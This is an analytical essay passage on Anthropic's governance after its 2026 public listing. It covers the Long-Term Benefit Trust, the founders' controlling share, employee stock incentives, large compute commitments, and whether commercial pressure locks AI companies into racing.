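The public benefit named in Anthropic's charter is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The company also created the Long-Term Benefit Trust so that shareholders would not choose all the directors. The trust's five trustees elect a majority of the board and are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic says it wanted directors to have incentives to weigh the public benefit properly when a decision could have consequences far beyond the company.

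Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes a further layer of control. The seven founders jointly hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Buyers of ordinary shares have no vote on most of the board, and the founders can outvote them on the rest. A hostile bidder or an activist fund would therefore have little hope of changing the company's direction.

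The trustees are less secure. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) described a "kill switch" that let a large majority of investors dismiss the trustees. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds that the structure in the filing lets the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, and thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

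Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50 when trading began on 19 November 2026 (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). At the opening price, an employee's 10,000 shares were worth $285,000 more than at the offer price. Employees could sell a tenth of their shares that day (Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). Employees who can help to overrule the trustees can now see each day how much a cautious decision might cost them. They have had a strong reason to watch the share price since the first day of trading, unlike most American executives before the 1980s.

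Before Anthropic's IPO, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because the company is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls a record, so a company with an unusual legal form can still raise a lot of money. But we can't observe what an ordinary corporation with the same business would have raised. Investors may also have accepted the structure because they don't expect it to cost them much, which is roughly what Lévesque would predict.

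### Is the commercial pressure locked in?

Lock-in is harder to test for in company structures than in benchmarks. AI companies came under pressure to put revenue first because they needed enormous amounts of money. They still need it, so we can't tell whether the pressure would outlast the need. If computing became cheap and companies still put revenue first, the case for lock-in would be stronger.

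Existing commitments make slowing down expensive. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so the commitments equal about twelve years of revenue at that rate. It had about $131 billion on hand before the share sale. Most of the rest must come from rapid growth or new investors, and a board that wanted to hold back a profitable model would have to explain how the company would pay.

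The directors who dismissed Altman are the best example of people who resisted commercial pressure and ended up worse off. Fried and Reiter draw a different lesson from the episode. They agree that people who can override investors may do too little, but warn that such people may also do too much, because nobody can hold them to account. OpenAI's directors nearly destroyed the company, most of them lost their seats, and some of its most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start potential competitors. If better judgement would have avoided this, the failure is weaker evidence that the market punishes anyone who puts safety first.

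Fried and Reiter give only one other example of investors who could not remove such guardians, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Its independent directors decided in 2021 to stop sales through its Israeli licensee. Unilever, which owned the company, responded by giving the licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel. In both cases the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted, though two cases are too few to establish a rule.

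Fried and Reiter also doubt that guardians at one or two companies would help society much, since competitors would take any business those companies declined. Anthropic seems to think similarly about slowing down. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic will accept evaluators inside the company but will adopt its other "Pacing the Frontier" proposals only if the whole industry does. Altman, too, says that companies and governments need to work together on safety.

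These statements fit lock-in well, because they describe a change that companies say they want but won't make alone. They are also convenient, since a company loses nothing by supporting restraint that its rivals are unlikely to accept. The companies' response to a proposed law that would bind all of them would be much better evidence. If they lobbied against it, the more likely explanation would be that they prefer the race.

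State officials in California and Delaware made it hard for OpenAI to weaken its nonprofit's control, because those states regulate nonprofits. The officials have no such power over Alphabet or Anthropic, which have been for-profit companies from the start.
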